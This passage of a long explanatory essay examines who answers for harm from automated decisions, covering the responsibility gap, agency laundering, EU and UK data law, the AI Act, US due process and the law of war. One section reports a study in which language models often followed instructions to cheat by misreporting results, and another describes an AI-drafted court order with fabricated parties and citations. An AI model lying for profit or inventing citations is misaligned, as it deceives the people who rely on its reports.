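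Such an agreement can settle who must explain a failure, pay for it or resign over it, but it can't make anyone guilty. A man who agrees to take the blame for someone else's murder isn't a murderer. The agreement also has to be fair. A general who is free to refuse a machine accepts a risk by using it, but a clerk who must sign suspensions or lose her job has little choice.

In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, Trystan Goetze thinks that developers and deployers have a duty to take responsibility even without an agreement. Goetze compares them to parents, who apologise when their child causes damage and try to put it right, even though they didn't control the child. By the same reasoning, developers and deployers should explain a computer system's decisions and repair the harm it does. If nobody can explain how it reaches its decisions, they should replace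 the system.

Sparrow uses the same comparison for the opposite purpose, arguing that blaming programmers for what an autonomous weapon does would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Most systems now in use seem more like younger children, since their suppliers still update them and their deployers can switch them off.

### Meaningful human control

People who debate autonomous weapons often call for "meaningful human control", and many of them have in mind a person who approves each attack. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different definition, based on the same philosophical work on control that Matthias had drawn on. It has two conditions:

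- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in its design or use is in a position to understand what it can do, and that others may justifiably hold that person responsible for its effects.

An automated system could meet both conditions without anyone approving its individual actions, and a system can fail them even with a person at the controls. The Uber test car in Tempe had an operator, but its software failed the tracking condition because it didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The housing office would fail the tracing condition if the clerk didn't understand the score, the manager never asked how it worked, and the supplier didn't know how the office would use it.

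The tracking condition leaves open whose reasons should count. The housing manager may want to save money, while the law entitles tenants to the right payment. A program that followed the manager's wishes perfectly could still wrongly suspend Lund. The account is therefore more useful as a standard for designing systems than as a way to divide blame afterwards. But a deployer who knowingly uses a system that fails either condition can't use a lack of control as an excuse, because they chose to do without it.

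Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) later divided the responsibility gap into at least four gaps. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the outcome to the people affected, no official who can explain it to the public, or nobody who recognises a duty to prevent harm. Some of these gaps come from the technology, and others from the way organisations and laws work.

### Responsibility that exists but is hidden

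Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability in computing in 1996, eight years before Matthias's article. The table applies them to the housing office.

| Barrier | Example |
|---|---|
| Many hands | The supplier, manager and clerk each contribute to a wrongful suspension |
| Bugs | The supplier says all software has faults, as if that excused this one |
| Blaming the computer | The clerk tells Lund that the computer stopped her money |
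| Ownership without liability | The supplier charges for the program, but its contract excludes liability for harm |

These barriers make it hard to find out who did what, or let people avoid the consequences. They can arise without machine learning, and they don't show that everyone involved was blameless. Nissenbaum proposed holding software developers strictly liable, like manufacturers of hazardous materials. Lund could then get her money without a long search for fault, but she wouldn't necessarily get an explanation.

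Rubel and his co-authors call one way of hiding responsibility agency laundering. A person or organisation that is morally responsible for a matter gives another person or process a part in causing the outcome. The responsible party obscures its own part by presenting the other as neutral, reliable or otherwise suitable, and then fails to account properly for what happened.

Their simplest example does not involve a computer. The head of a university department wants to abolish a subject without facing the anger of those who teach it, so she appoints a committee whose members she knows will vote to abolish it. When colleagues complain, she says that it was the committee's decision. If she had set up a full committee because she believed the department should be run democratically, she would have had nothing to hide, even if she had expected the same vote.

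Rubel and colleagues consider Facebook a clear case too. In 2017, ProPublica found that the company's automated system let advertisers target a category of users called "Jew hater". Facebook replied that algorithms had created the category from what users had typed into their profiles, and that the company had never intended or expected such a use. The case is less clear than that of the university committee, whose vote was certain from the start. But Facebook had chosen to run its advertising with very little human monitoring, and the algorithms' behaviour doesn't explain that choice.

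Responsibility can also be hidden without anyone intending it. Dan Davies, a British writer and former bank analyst, calls this an "accountability sink" in his 2024 book *The Unaccountability Machine*. An organisation uses a rule or procedure to make a decision, the staff who deal with the public have no power to change it, and complaints never reach anyone who does. In one of his examples, from 1999, airline staff at Amsterdam's airport put 440 ground squirrels into a shredder because the animals had arrived without the right papers. The Louisiana officials who wrote to Calvin Alexander were in a similar position.

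Matthias now seems as concerned with power as with machines that learn. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

Computers can also make responsibility easier to trace. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) points out that people under stress have always made decisions that are hard to reconstruct, while an AI system can record what information it used and which options it rejected. Such records could improve on an officer's memory. But they help only if an independent body can read them, and the Pentagon's inquiry into Minab is still secret.

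### A dial between honesty and profit

People may also behave worse when they can leave the details to a machine. In 2025 Nils Köbis and colleagues published 13 studies in *Nature*, with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people saw a die roll and reported the result, earning more money for reporting higher numbers. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest.

Other participants had a machine report for them. About 75% were honest when they wrote explicit rules for it, but only 12% to 16% were when they set a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit. In further studies, participants gave written instructions to human helpers or to large language models. The models were much more likely than the human helpers to follow an instruction to cheat as much as possible. Warnings against cheating reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't stop it.

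The stakes were small and the cheating hurt nobody badly, so the percentages can't be used to predict how a government office or an army would behave. But the participants had no excuse, because everyone who turned the dial towards profit did so deliberately. The dial let them benefit from a lie without having to state it explicitly. A manager who orders a 20% cut in overpayments and never asks how the program will achieve it has much the same advantage.

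### A judge who signed

On 20 July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued an order that blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public education. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been part of the case, quoted phrases that weren't in the law, and cited statements from four people who, in the appeals court's words, "may not even exist".

The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. The judge replaced the order with a corrected version, backdated to 20 July, and refused to restore the original to the public record. He called the mistakes clerical and declined to explain further (ABA Journal, *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*). In October, after an inquiry from Senator Chuck Grassley, he explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI tool, to help draft the order, and that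 the draft had not gone through the usual review. He blamed "a lapse in human oversight" (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*).

Even the corrected order cited a case that doesn't exist. On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit cancelled the judge's later injunction against the law and sent the case to a different judge. Its opinion described the proceedings as "a botch job, to say the least" (quoted in Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*).

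The appeals court didn't need to work out which errors came from the software and which from the clerk, because the orders were the judge's and he had to answer for them. AI use was only one ground for the decision. The court also thought he had misread Supreme Court precedent, and one of its three judges joined only the final paragraph of the opinion. The court imposed no sanction on him, whereas lawyers who file invented citations can face fines. The plaintiffs lost their protection against the law, at least for now.

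Even this much accountability required opponents who read the order closely and kept a copy, a senator who asked questions, and a higher court with power over the case. Lund, by contrast, has a suspension letter and probably no lawyer.

### Which gaps are real?

The arguments establish that when a system causes harm, there can be nobody who is to blame, and therefore nobody who deserves punishment, if no one could have foreseen the harm with reasonable care and it was reasonable to use the system. Such cases are hard to identify in practice. To know that the housing office's error was one of them, someone would have to examine what the supplier tested, what the manager knew and what the clerk could see. The people involved therefore have to answer questions before anyone can conclude that none of them is to blame.

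None of the arguments shows that harm must go uncompensated, because a law can make a company or agency pay without proof of fault. Nor do they show that nobody can have a duty to answer for the harm, because that duty can be part of someone's job. Where nobody has that duty, lawmakers or managers have failed to assign it, and they can still do so.

The duty can also begin before the organisation accepts it. Johnson (2022, *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*) describes accountability as a social practice that can grow out of public demands for an explanation, even if the first demands get no response. Johnson also cites a principle from a professional body, the Association for Computing Machinery, that institutions should be responsible for decisions made by the algorithms they use, even when they can't explain those decisions in detail. Under that principle, the housing office would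 have to answer for Lund's suspension even if nobody could explain her score.

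## What does the law require when a computer decides about a person?

The principle that institutions should answer for their algorithms comes from a professional body, so Anna Lund couldn't sue anyone for ignoring it. To sue, she needs a law that gives someone a duty towards her. Much of Europe's law on automated decisions about people derives from a statute France enacted in January 1978.

### One word in a French statute

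The French data protection act had a stricter rule for courts than for public bodies and private firms. In the version that the Sénat, France's upper house, adopted on first reading, a court decision that assessed someone's behaviour could not be based on an automated profile of that person, whereas a decision by a public body or private firm could not be based *solely* on such a profile.

The extra word makes a large difference. The rule for courts would have barred the Wisconsin judge who sentenced Eric Loomis from using Loomis's risk scores even as one reason among several. The other rule allows a housing office to use Lund's score as long as something else also supports the decision. The act also gave people a right to know and contest the reasoning behind automated processing when its results were used against them.

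France still has the stricter rule for its courts. *Amendement n° CL104* (Forteza, 2018) restated it when parliament adapted the act to new EU law. The same reform let French agencies make more decisions entirely by computer. But the Constitutional Council, which reviews statutes, ruled that an agency may not base a decision about an individual solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval. French agencies therefore cannot leave such decisions to the kind of machine on which Matthias based his argument for a responsibility gap.

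### Article 22 and the clerk with a button

The EU adopted the weaker French rule for everyone. The Future of Privacy Forum (2022), a think tank, traces it through a 1995 directive to Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Stopping Lund's rent money would easily count as such an effect.

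An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. In the third, the authorising law must contain suitable safeguards.

Public bodies mostly rely on the third exception. Dutch law, for example, lets them automate decisions that a legal duty or public task requires, unless those decisions are based on profiling. They can therefore automate a fixed speeding fine but not a suspension based on Lund's score.

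An organisation could try to avoid Article 22 by having a clerk approve the computer's decisions without reviewing them, since the decisions would then not be "solely" automated. EU regulators' guidance therefore counts human involvement only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took the same approach with drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their role little more than symbolic and ordered the company to explain the decisions. Later that year another Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply.

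The GDPR doesn't cover police forces and prisons when they investigate crimes or carry out sentences. A separate directive does. Under it, national law can authorise fully automated decisions with adverse legal effects only if the affected person can at least obtain human intervention. An EU country that copied Louisiana's parole rule would have to give someone the power to review a case like Calvin Alexander's.

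### Who decides when a bank follows a score?

Scores create another way round Article 22, because one organisation can calculate a score and another can act on it. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered this in *SCHUFA Holding* in December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency described its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

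The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract with the person. The judges reasoned that otherwise neither the agency nor the bank would have to explain the refusal, because the agency would say it had decided nothing and the bank would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

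The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice didn't set a percentage, so it is open to argument whether a score counts as a decision when the lender relies on it less. If a bank refuses 190 of 200 low-scoring applicants, the agency has plainly made a decision about them. But if the bank reads their bank statements and then refuses 120, the agency can reasonably argue that the bank decided.

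The *SCHUFA* test depends on how people use the output in practice, which makes it better than a test based on the job title of whoever signs. It also gives the score's producer a reason to find out how its customers use the score. The ruling concerned private contracts, but its reasoning would also apply to a public body that buys scores from an outside agency and follows them.

### An explanation that a person can use

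In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check. The firm behind the check, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, wouldn't fully explain it. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and in February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on what that phrase requires.

A company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, which personal data it used and how it used them to reach an automated decision. Handing over a complex formula or listing every step of the computation doesn't meet this requirement. The Court suggested that it may be enough to tell a person how much the outcome would have changed if the data had been different.

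Lund's office might write that her score was 71 because tax records showed more income than she had declared. It might add that the difference came from summer wages, and that the score would have been 52 if the program had assigned those wages to the months when she earned them. She would then know to send in her summer payslips. The regression formula behind the score would be a more complete explanation but much less useful to her.

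The judgment also limits the use of trade secrets as a defence. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the secret against the person's right to know. National law can't bypass this weighing by always protecting the secret.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. The change would also let firms rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. Addleshaw Goddard (2026), a law firm, reported in July that disagreement over the wider package had delayed a vote.

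### The AI Act puts duties on the deployer

People usually invoke the GDPR after a decision has gone wrong. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is meant to prevent such mistakes by imposing duties on developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems before and during use. The high-risk examples on the European Commission's page *Law Enforcement* include a tool that informs parole decisions and one that a prison uses to predict reoffending. Examples on other Commission pages include software that assists judges and software that decides on public benefits.

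The Commission does not classify some systems that mainly retrieve information as high-risk, including number plate readers and maps that predict burglaries without linking them to individuals. Software that collects and sorts a prisoner's convictions for an officer to read is also exempt, because it counts as preparation. This exemption is sensible if the officer reads the whole file, but the order of the documents could influence the result if the officer reads only the first page.

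The Act's definition of AI also excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging would probably not have met it, even though the scheme harmed far more people than most machine learning systems have. The GDPR has no such limit, so it covers a crude formula as well as a neural network.

For systems within its scope, the Act has four main requirements:

- **Human oversight.** Developers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 26*, which sets out deployers' duties, requires them to assign overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority".
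- **Records.** Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.
- **Impact assessment.** Before first use, a public body must describe who could be affected, the specific risks to their rights, the planned oversight and how people can complain. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* adds that it must send the results to the supervising authority.
- **Notice and explanation.** Deployers must tell people that they use the system to make or assist decisions about them, and must explain its role on request.

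This form of oversight meets two of the conditions a clerk needs to refuse a recommendation: competence and authority. The article doesn't guarantee enough time or a second source of information, although it requires "necessary support", which a strict regulator could read to include both. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also very short. Many Robodebt recipients took years to find out why they owed money, and by then a deployer that kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted the evidence.

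Police who search recorded images for a face must also request authorisation, either beforehand or within 48 hours. It must come from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to review by a court. Police do not need authorisation when they first identify a potential suspect from verifiable facts linked to the crime. The search that produced Robert Williams's name in Detroit would probably have qualified for this exception. A different provision forbids any decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match. Detectives in his case could have argued that they did not rely solely on the match because they also had a line-up, although it added little.

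The Act normally requires two competent people to verify a biometric match before anyone acts on it. But national lawmakers can exempt the police if they consider the requirement disproportionate, according to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm.

### What applies in December 2026

Most of these duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which lawmakers adopted in June, postponed them by 16 months.

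| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on predicting crime by an individual from profiling or personality alone | In force since February 2025 |
| Oversight, logs, impact assessment and notice for policing, justice and benefits | Begins on 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for systems already in use on that date | Apply only after a significant design change, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 |
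| Individual right to an explanation | Began on 2 August 2026, with doubtful practical effect |

According to the regulation, lawmakers delayed the requirements because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the bodies that would supervise and certify the systems, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that by late July only five countries had fully notified the Commission of a contact point for supervision. A duty to report to an authority that doesn't exist would protect nobody, but the delay also rewards governments for missing their own deadlines. An agency that installs a risk score in November 2027 can run it unchanged until the summer of 2030.

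According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, the right to an explanation applies from 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. If a tenant invokes the right today, the housing office will probably reply that no system yet counts as high-risk.

Once it takes effect, the right to explanation will go further than the GDPR in one respect. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, it covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output", even if a clerk plays a real part in them. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects it to remain secondary to the GDPR. The consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), campaigned for the right because people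 can't challenge a decision they don't understand.

The Act doesn't create a right to compensation. The Commission had proposed a separate directive on liability for AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Each country decides whether regulators can fine its public authorities.

### Britain reverses the default

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it in February 2026. The old rule prohibited significant automated decisions unless an exception applied. The new one permits them on nearly any lawful basis, but keeps tight limits on those that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

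The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make their case, contest the result and get a person to intervene. A decision counts as automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. Police can withhold these safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as practicable.

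The government argued that the old rule was unclear and had discouraged organisations from using automation that would benefit the public. It expected the whole Act, most of which concerns other uses of data, to add £10 billion to the economy over ten years. The argument about automation has some merit, since a program that makes fewer mistakes than officials helps people only if the law lets an agency use it.

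The remaining safeguards work only if the people affected act. Most recipients in the first Robodebt pilots never made contact, and Michigan treated silence as evidence of fraud. The old British rule required an organisation to establish that an exception applied before it automated a decision, but under the new rule a person who doesn't open the letter may get no human review.

### Notice, reasons and a chance to contest

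The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. Its main protection against automated government decisions is the Constitution, which forbids a state to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. The Supreme Court treats a benefit as property if someone already receives it and is legally entitled to it. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), it held that New York had to offer welfare recipients a hearing before cutting off their payments.

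In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court set out a test for how much process a person is due. Judges weigh the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and the likely value of an extra safeguard, and the cost to the government.

Suppose Lund's office suspends 500 allowances a year and 100 of those suspensions are wrong. A hearing before each suspension would take €150 of staff time, and the hearings would catch 80 of the 100 mistakes. They would cost €75,000 a year, or about €940 for each mistake prevented. If everyone also kept receiving their €600 allowance during the month before the hearing, the office would pay €240,000 to the 400 people it was right to suspend. Assuming it never recovered that money, the total cost would be about €3,900 for each mistake prevented. That is a lot for an office to spend on administration, but much less than losing her flat would cost Lund.

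In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron argued that automation had undermined these protections. Letters often gave no reasons because the software had not recorded any, and hearing officers tended to trust the computer. Programmers also accidentally changed policy when they translated it into code. In Colorado, they built more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system, which produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions.

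Citron wanted systems to keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision. Hearing officers would learn about automation bias and explain in detail how far they had relied on a computer. Agencies would test their software and let the public see how it interpreted the rules. Citron also thought courts applying *Mathews* should not weigh a hearing's cost against the benefit to one claimant alone, because a hearing that exposes a faulty line of code can help everyone the code affects. If a single error caused all 100 of the wrongful suspensions in Lund's office, the first thorough hearing could prevent most of the rest.

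### The formula Idaho kept secret

In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a judge made Idaho disclose the formula it used to set yearly Medicaid budgets for the care of adults with developmental disabilities. In 2011 some people's budgets had fallen sharply, and the letters notifying them didn't explain why. When the ACLU asked how the state had calculated the figures, officials called the formula a trade secret.

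The state had built the formula from past spending records but threw out most of them because they were incomplete or made no sense. In March 2016 the judge ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their property, and that the state's notices and appeals didn't give them a fair chance to contest a budget. In a 2017 settlement covering a class of about 4,000 people, the state agreed to develop a new method.

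Courts accept the reading of a tested speed camera without asking a driver to understand the circuitry. An agency can argue that it likewise doesn't need to explain every calculation, but that argument works only if its instrument is accurate, and Idaho's wasn't. A speed camera also measures something that has already happened, whereas a budget or risk score depends on choices about which facts should count.

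*K.W.* is strong evidence that a court can examine a formula and reject it, but the case took more than four years. Due process also has limits that expertise cannot overcome. It binds governments but not private companies, and it protects only recognised interests. A prisoner hoping for parole usually has no such interest, so Alexander could not rely on due process as Idaho's Medicaid recipients did.

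### A White House memo and a repealed act

The president's budget office sets separate rules for federal agencies. Its memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, calls an AI use "high-impact" when the output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, binding or similarly significant effect. For these uses, the agency must test the system, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. It must also offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver.

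This resembles the EU's list and began earlier. But the memorandum exempts national security systems, and a president can withdraw it without asking Congress. It doesn't give someone harmed by a federal system a right to sue when an agency ignores the memorandum, and it doesn't bind states, which run most prisons and unemployment schemes.

State law is still changing. Colorado passed the first broad state AI act in 2024, but the governor signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law*, 2026). They postponed the act, then replaced it on 14 May 2026, before it took effect.

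The replacement for Colorado's AI Act drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and mandatory impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). It keeps duties on notice, records and human review. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), these duties apply when automated tools "materially influence" an important decision about a consumer, and they start on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays them. As of December 2026, neither Colorado law is in effect.

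The new threshold is an improvement on "solely", because a company can't avoid it just by having an employee approve the computer's decisions. A person denied a flat may also benefit more from notice and human review than from an impact assessment in a company's files. But the old act would have required companies to look for discrimination that no individual applicant can see.

### What happened when people checked

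Canada has one of the longest records with impact assessments. Since 2020, its Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal agencies to complete a questionnaire before they automate an administrative decision. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels. A computer may decide alone at the lower two levels, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two. The agency must publish the assessment and tell people how to challenge a decision.

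In 2024 researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University published a list of about 300 automated tools in Canadian government, when agencies had published fewer than 20 assessments. The assessments had therefore told the public little about the government's use of automation. The two figures don't give a compliance rate, because the directive doesn't cover older systems or tools that play no part in decisions about people. In November 2025 the government published a register of more than 400 AI systems.

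Rieke, Bogen and Robinson argue in *Public Scrutiny of Automated Decisions* that basic facts about a system matter more than its source code. People can't question a system they have never heard of, and many successful investigations began with a system's purpose, inputs and results. A good register discloses a system's purpose at little expense. Britain made entries in its register compulsory for government departments in early 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that it had only 33 records by January 2025.

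A register entry is also the deployer's own description of its system. The entry for Amsterdam's Smart Check reported encouraging results from the bias analysis, but it was journalists with access to the pilot data who established what had gone wrong afterwards. A register gives journalists a starting point, but a tenant who finds her city's risk score in it still has no decision to appeal and no official assigned to her case.

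Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit each year, publish a summary and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, and the students found 18 audits and 13 notices.

Some of the other employers may not have used such tools. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether a company is breaking the law or isn't covered by it.

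The state comptroller's office, which audits public bodies, looked at enforcement in December 2025. The city had received only two complaints in two years. Few were to be expected, since applicants who never received a notice would not know that software had rejected them. The city had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. A first violation carries a fine of up to $500, which many large employers could treat as a minor expense.

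### What could Lund obtain, and at what cost?

The laws differ in how much a computer must contribute before they apply, and in what they then offer the person affected.

| Measure | When it applies | Whom the person can question | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Solely automated decision, or a score that others rely on heavily | Whoever made the decision or the score | Explanation, human review, compensation |
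| UK rules | No meaningful human involvement | The organisation that decided | Explanation, human review, compensation |
| EU AI Act's right to explanation | Decision based on a high-risk system's output | The deployer | Explanation |
| US due process | Government takes away a protected interest | A hearing officer, then a court | A new decision or restored benefits |
| US federal memo | Output is a principal basis | The agency | Human review or appeal |
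| Registers and impact assessments | Depends on the scheme | Usually nobody about their own case | None directly |
| New York City's audit law | Tool substantially assists or replaces judgement in hiring | The city's enforcement agency | A fine for the employer |

For Lund, the GDPR and due process are the most useful, because each gives her a named body to question and a court she can turn to. Registers, audits and impact assessments can't restore her allowance, but they might have stopped the office from using a bad score. They mainly take up agencies' staff time. For the AI Act, the Commission estimated in 2021 that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical €170,000 high-risk system, and that human oversight would cost its user another €5,000 to €8,000 a year. The EU's reasons for postponing the rules suggest those figures were too low.

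Even the higher figure for oversight would pay for only about 53 hearings in Lund's office, at €150 each. If the program flags 500 tenants a year, that budget comes to about €16 per tenant, enough for an overseer to spend a few minutes on the file but not to telephone the tenant.

Such estimates also leave out the burden on the person who complains. Idaho's Medicaid recipients needed the ACLU's help and more than four years of litigation. The Austrian woman needed a ruling from the EU's highest court to establish what a company had to tell her about a refused phone contract worth €10 a month.

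## What rules apply to computer decisions in war?

The laws that might help Anna Lund do not cover war. The EU's AI Act excludes military systems, and the White House memorandum exempts national security systems. Armed forces have to follow the law of war, also called international humanitarian law. Most of it is older than targeting software, but commanders must obey it whatever tools they use.

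### Distinguish, presume, verify

The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, explains how these rules apply to a target list.

Commanders must distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian buildings from military objectives. A building is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A database entry that was correct in 2013 therefore doesn't make a building a lawful target in 2026.

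If there is doubt about a building that normally has a civilian use, such as a school, commanders must presume that it is civilian. The Pentagon's manual on the law of war has contained a similar general presumption since 2023. The treaty doesn't define doubt as a percentage, so if software rates a house 70% likely to be a command post, a person has to judge from the evidence behind the score whether the remaining doubt is enough to protect it.

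Finally, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target. What is feasible depends on the time, information and resources available, so a crew under fire can do less than staff planning to bomb a building next week. Better software can make this duty stricter, because a planner can hardly call it unfeasible to compare old and new satellite images once a computer can do it in seconds. The duty to take care also continues during an attack. A commander who learns after the first missile that the building is a school must stop the next one if possible.

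### When an avoidable error isn't a crime

If an air force destroys a warehouse that it believes is full of missiles and kills a family living there, the legal result depends on what its people knew and what they did to find out.

| What happened | Did the state breach its duties? | Did anyone commit a war crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff checked recent images, but the family moved in overnight | Not on the US view | No |
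| Staff honestly relied on an old record that a quick check would have corrected | Yes | Probably not |
| A commander knew the record was unreliable and attacked without checking | Yes | Courts have used different tests |
| A commander knew that only a family was there | Yes | Yes |

In the second row, the state has failed to take feasible precautions. But the International Criminal Court's treaty, which the United States has not joined, makes it a crime to attack civilian objects *intentionally*. A careless planner who believed the warehouse held missiles didn't intend to attack a home.

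The third row is harder. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, while the International Criminal Court's treaty generally requires intent and knowledge. The difference could matter for Minab if commanders bypassed warnings about old data, because someone who dismisses such a warning knows the target might be wrong but may not know it is a school.

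Just Security describes dereliction of duty, an offence under US military law, as a more realistic charge. A prosecutor would need to show only that a person had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it. But the offence applies only to uniformed personnel, so it would not cover a civilian analyst who failed to correct a database entry or a company that supplied the software.

### War torts

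A state that breaches its duties owes reparation, but normally to another state, and the victims usually have no court where they can claim it. If an attack was lawful, nobody owes the victims anything. Rebecca Crootof, the law professor who blames the Pentagon as an institution for Minab, has proposed "war torts" to fill this gap. A tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim money, whether or not anyone committed a crime. For example, a driver who carelessly injures a pedestrian may have to pay compensation without going to prison.

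Crootof first made the proposal in 2016 for autonomous weapons, which might seriously violate the law of war without anyone intending it. *War Torts* (2022) extended it to all civilian harm in armed conflict, including harm from lawful attacks. The state would pay, so victims wouldn't have to work out whether an analyst, a commander or a programmer was at fault.

The proposal would also give states a financial reason to check their targets. Suppose an armed force plans to hit 1,000 buildings, and its database wrongly lists one of them, a home for 50 people, as a barracks. Rechecking every entry would cost $2 million. If the state owed $500,000 for each death and the strike killed everyone in the home, it would owe $25 million for skipping the check, whereas at present it might owe nothing.

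A rich state might treat such payments as a fee for careless bombing, and the states that bomb most have the least reason to sign up. Payment also doesn't explain the strike, although a body that decided claims would at least have to establish whose weapon hit the building. At present, payment is voluntary. Congress has authorised the Pentagon to spend up to $3 million a year on payments to civilians harmed by its operations, but the Pentagon reported making none in 2020.

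### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The best-known American rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. According to Lawfare, the directive only determines which systems need an extra review by senior officials, though many people think it bans some weapons. Under its definition, a weapon is autonomous if, once someone has switched it on, it can select and attack targets without further human input. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

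The Department of Defense text requires designers of both kinds of weapon to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might exercise that judgment beforehand, by deciding where and when to launch the weapon, so a person doesn't have to approve each shot.

The directive doesn't define "appropriate". The United States told a UN meeting in 2016 that the wording was deliberately flexible, because the right level of judgement depends on the weapon and the setting. That is reasonable, since a ship defending itself against missiles has less time than staff planning a raid. But Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised directive for not resolving the ambiguity, and a commander accused of using too little judgement could always argue that the level was appropriate at the time.

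In 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, a deadline that NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put at early September. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes one problem an update could fix. An operator sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks nearby, it is unclear whether they are still attacking a group that a person selected.

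The same weapon can also fall into either category depending on how its user operates it. The article gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril that can reportedly find and attack a target by itself. In 2023, the company's chief executive said an operator still had to make the final decision. If that requirement were dropped, the drone could go from semi-autonomous to autonomous without being modified.

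### Why a recommended target falls outside the rules

These definitions depend on who selects the target, so they largely don't cover software that recommends one. Directive 3000.09 explicitly excludes systems that aren't weapon systems, such as a program that only ranks buildings as possible targets. The missile later fired at the chosen building doesn't count as autonomous, because a person approved the target.

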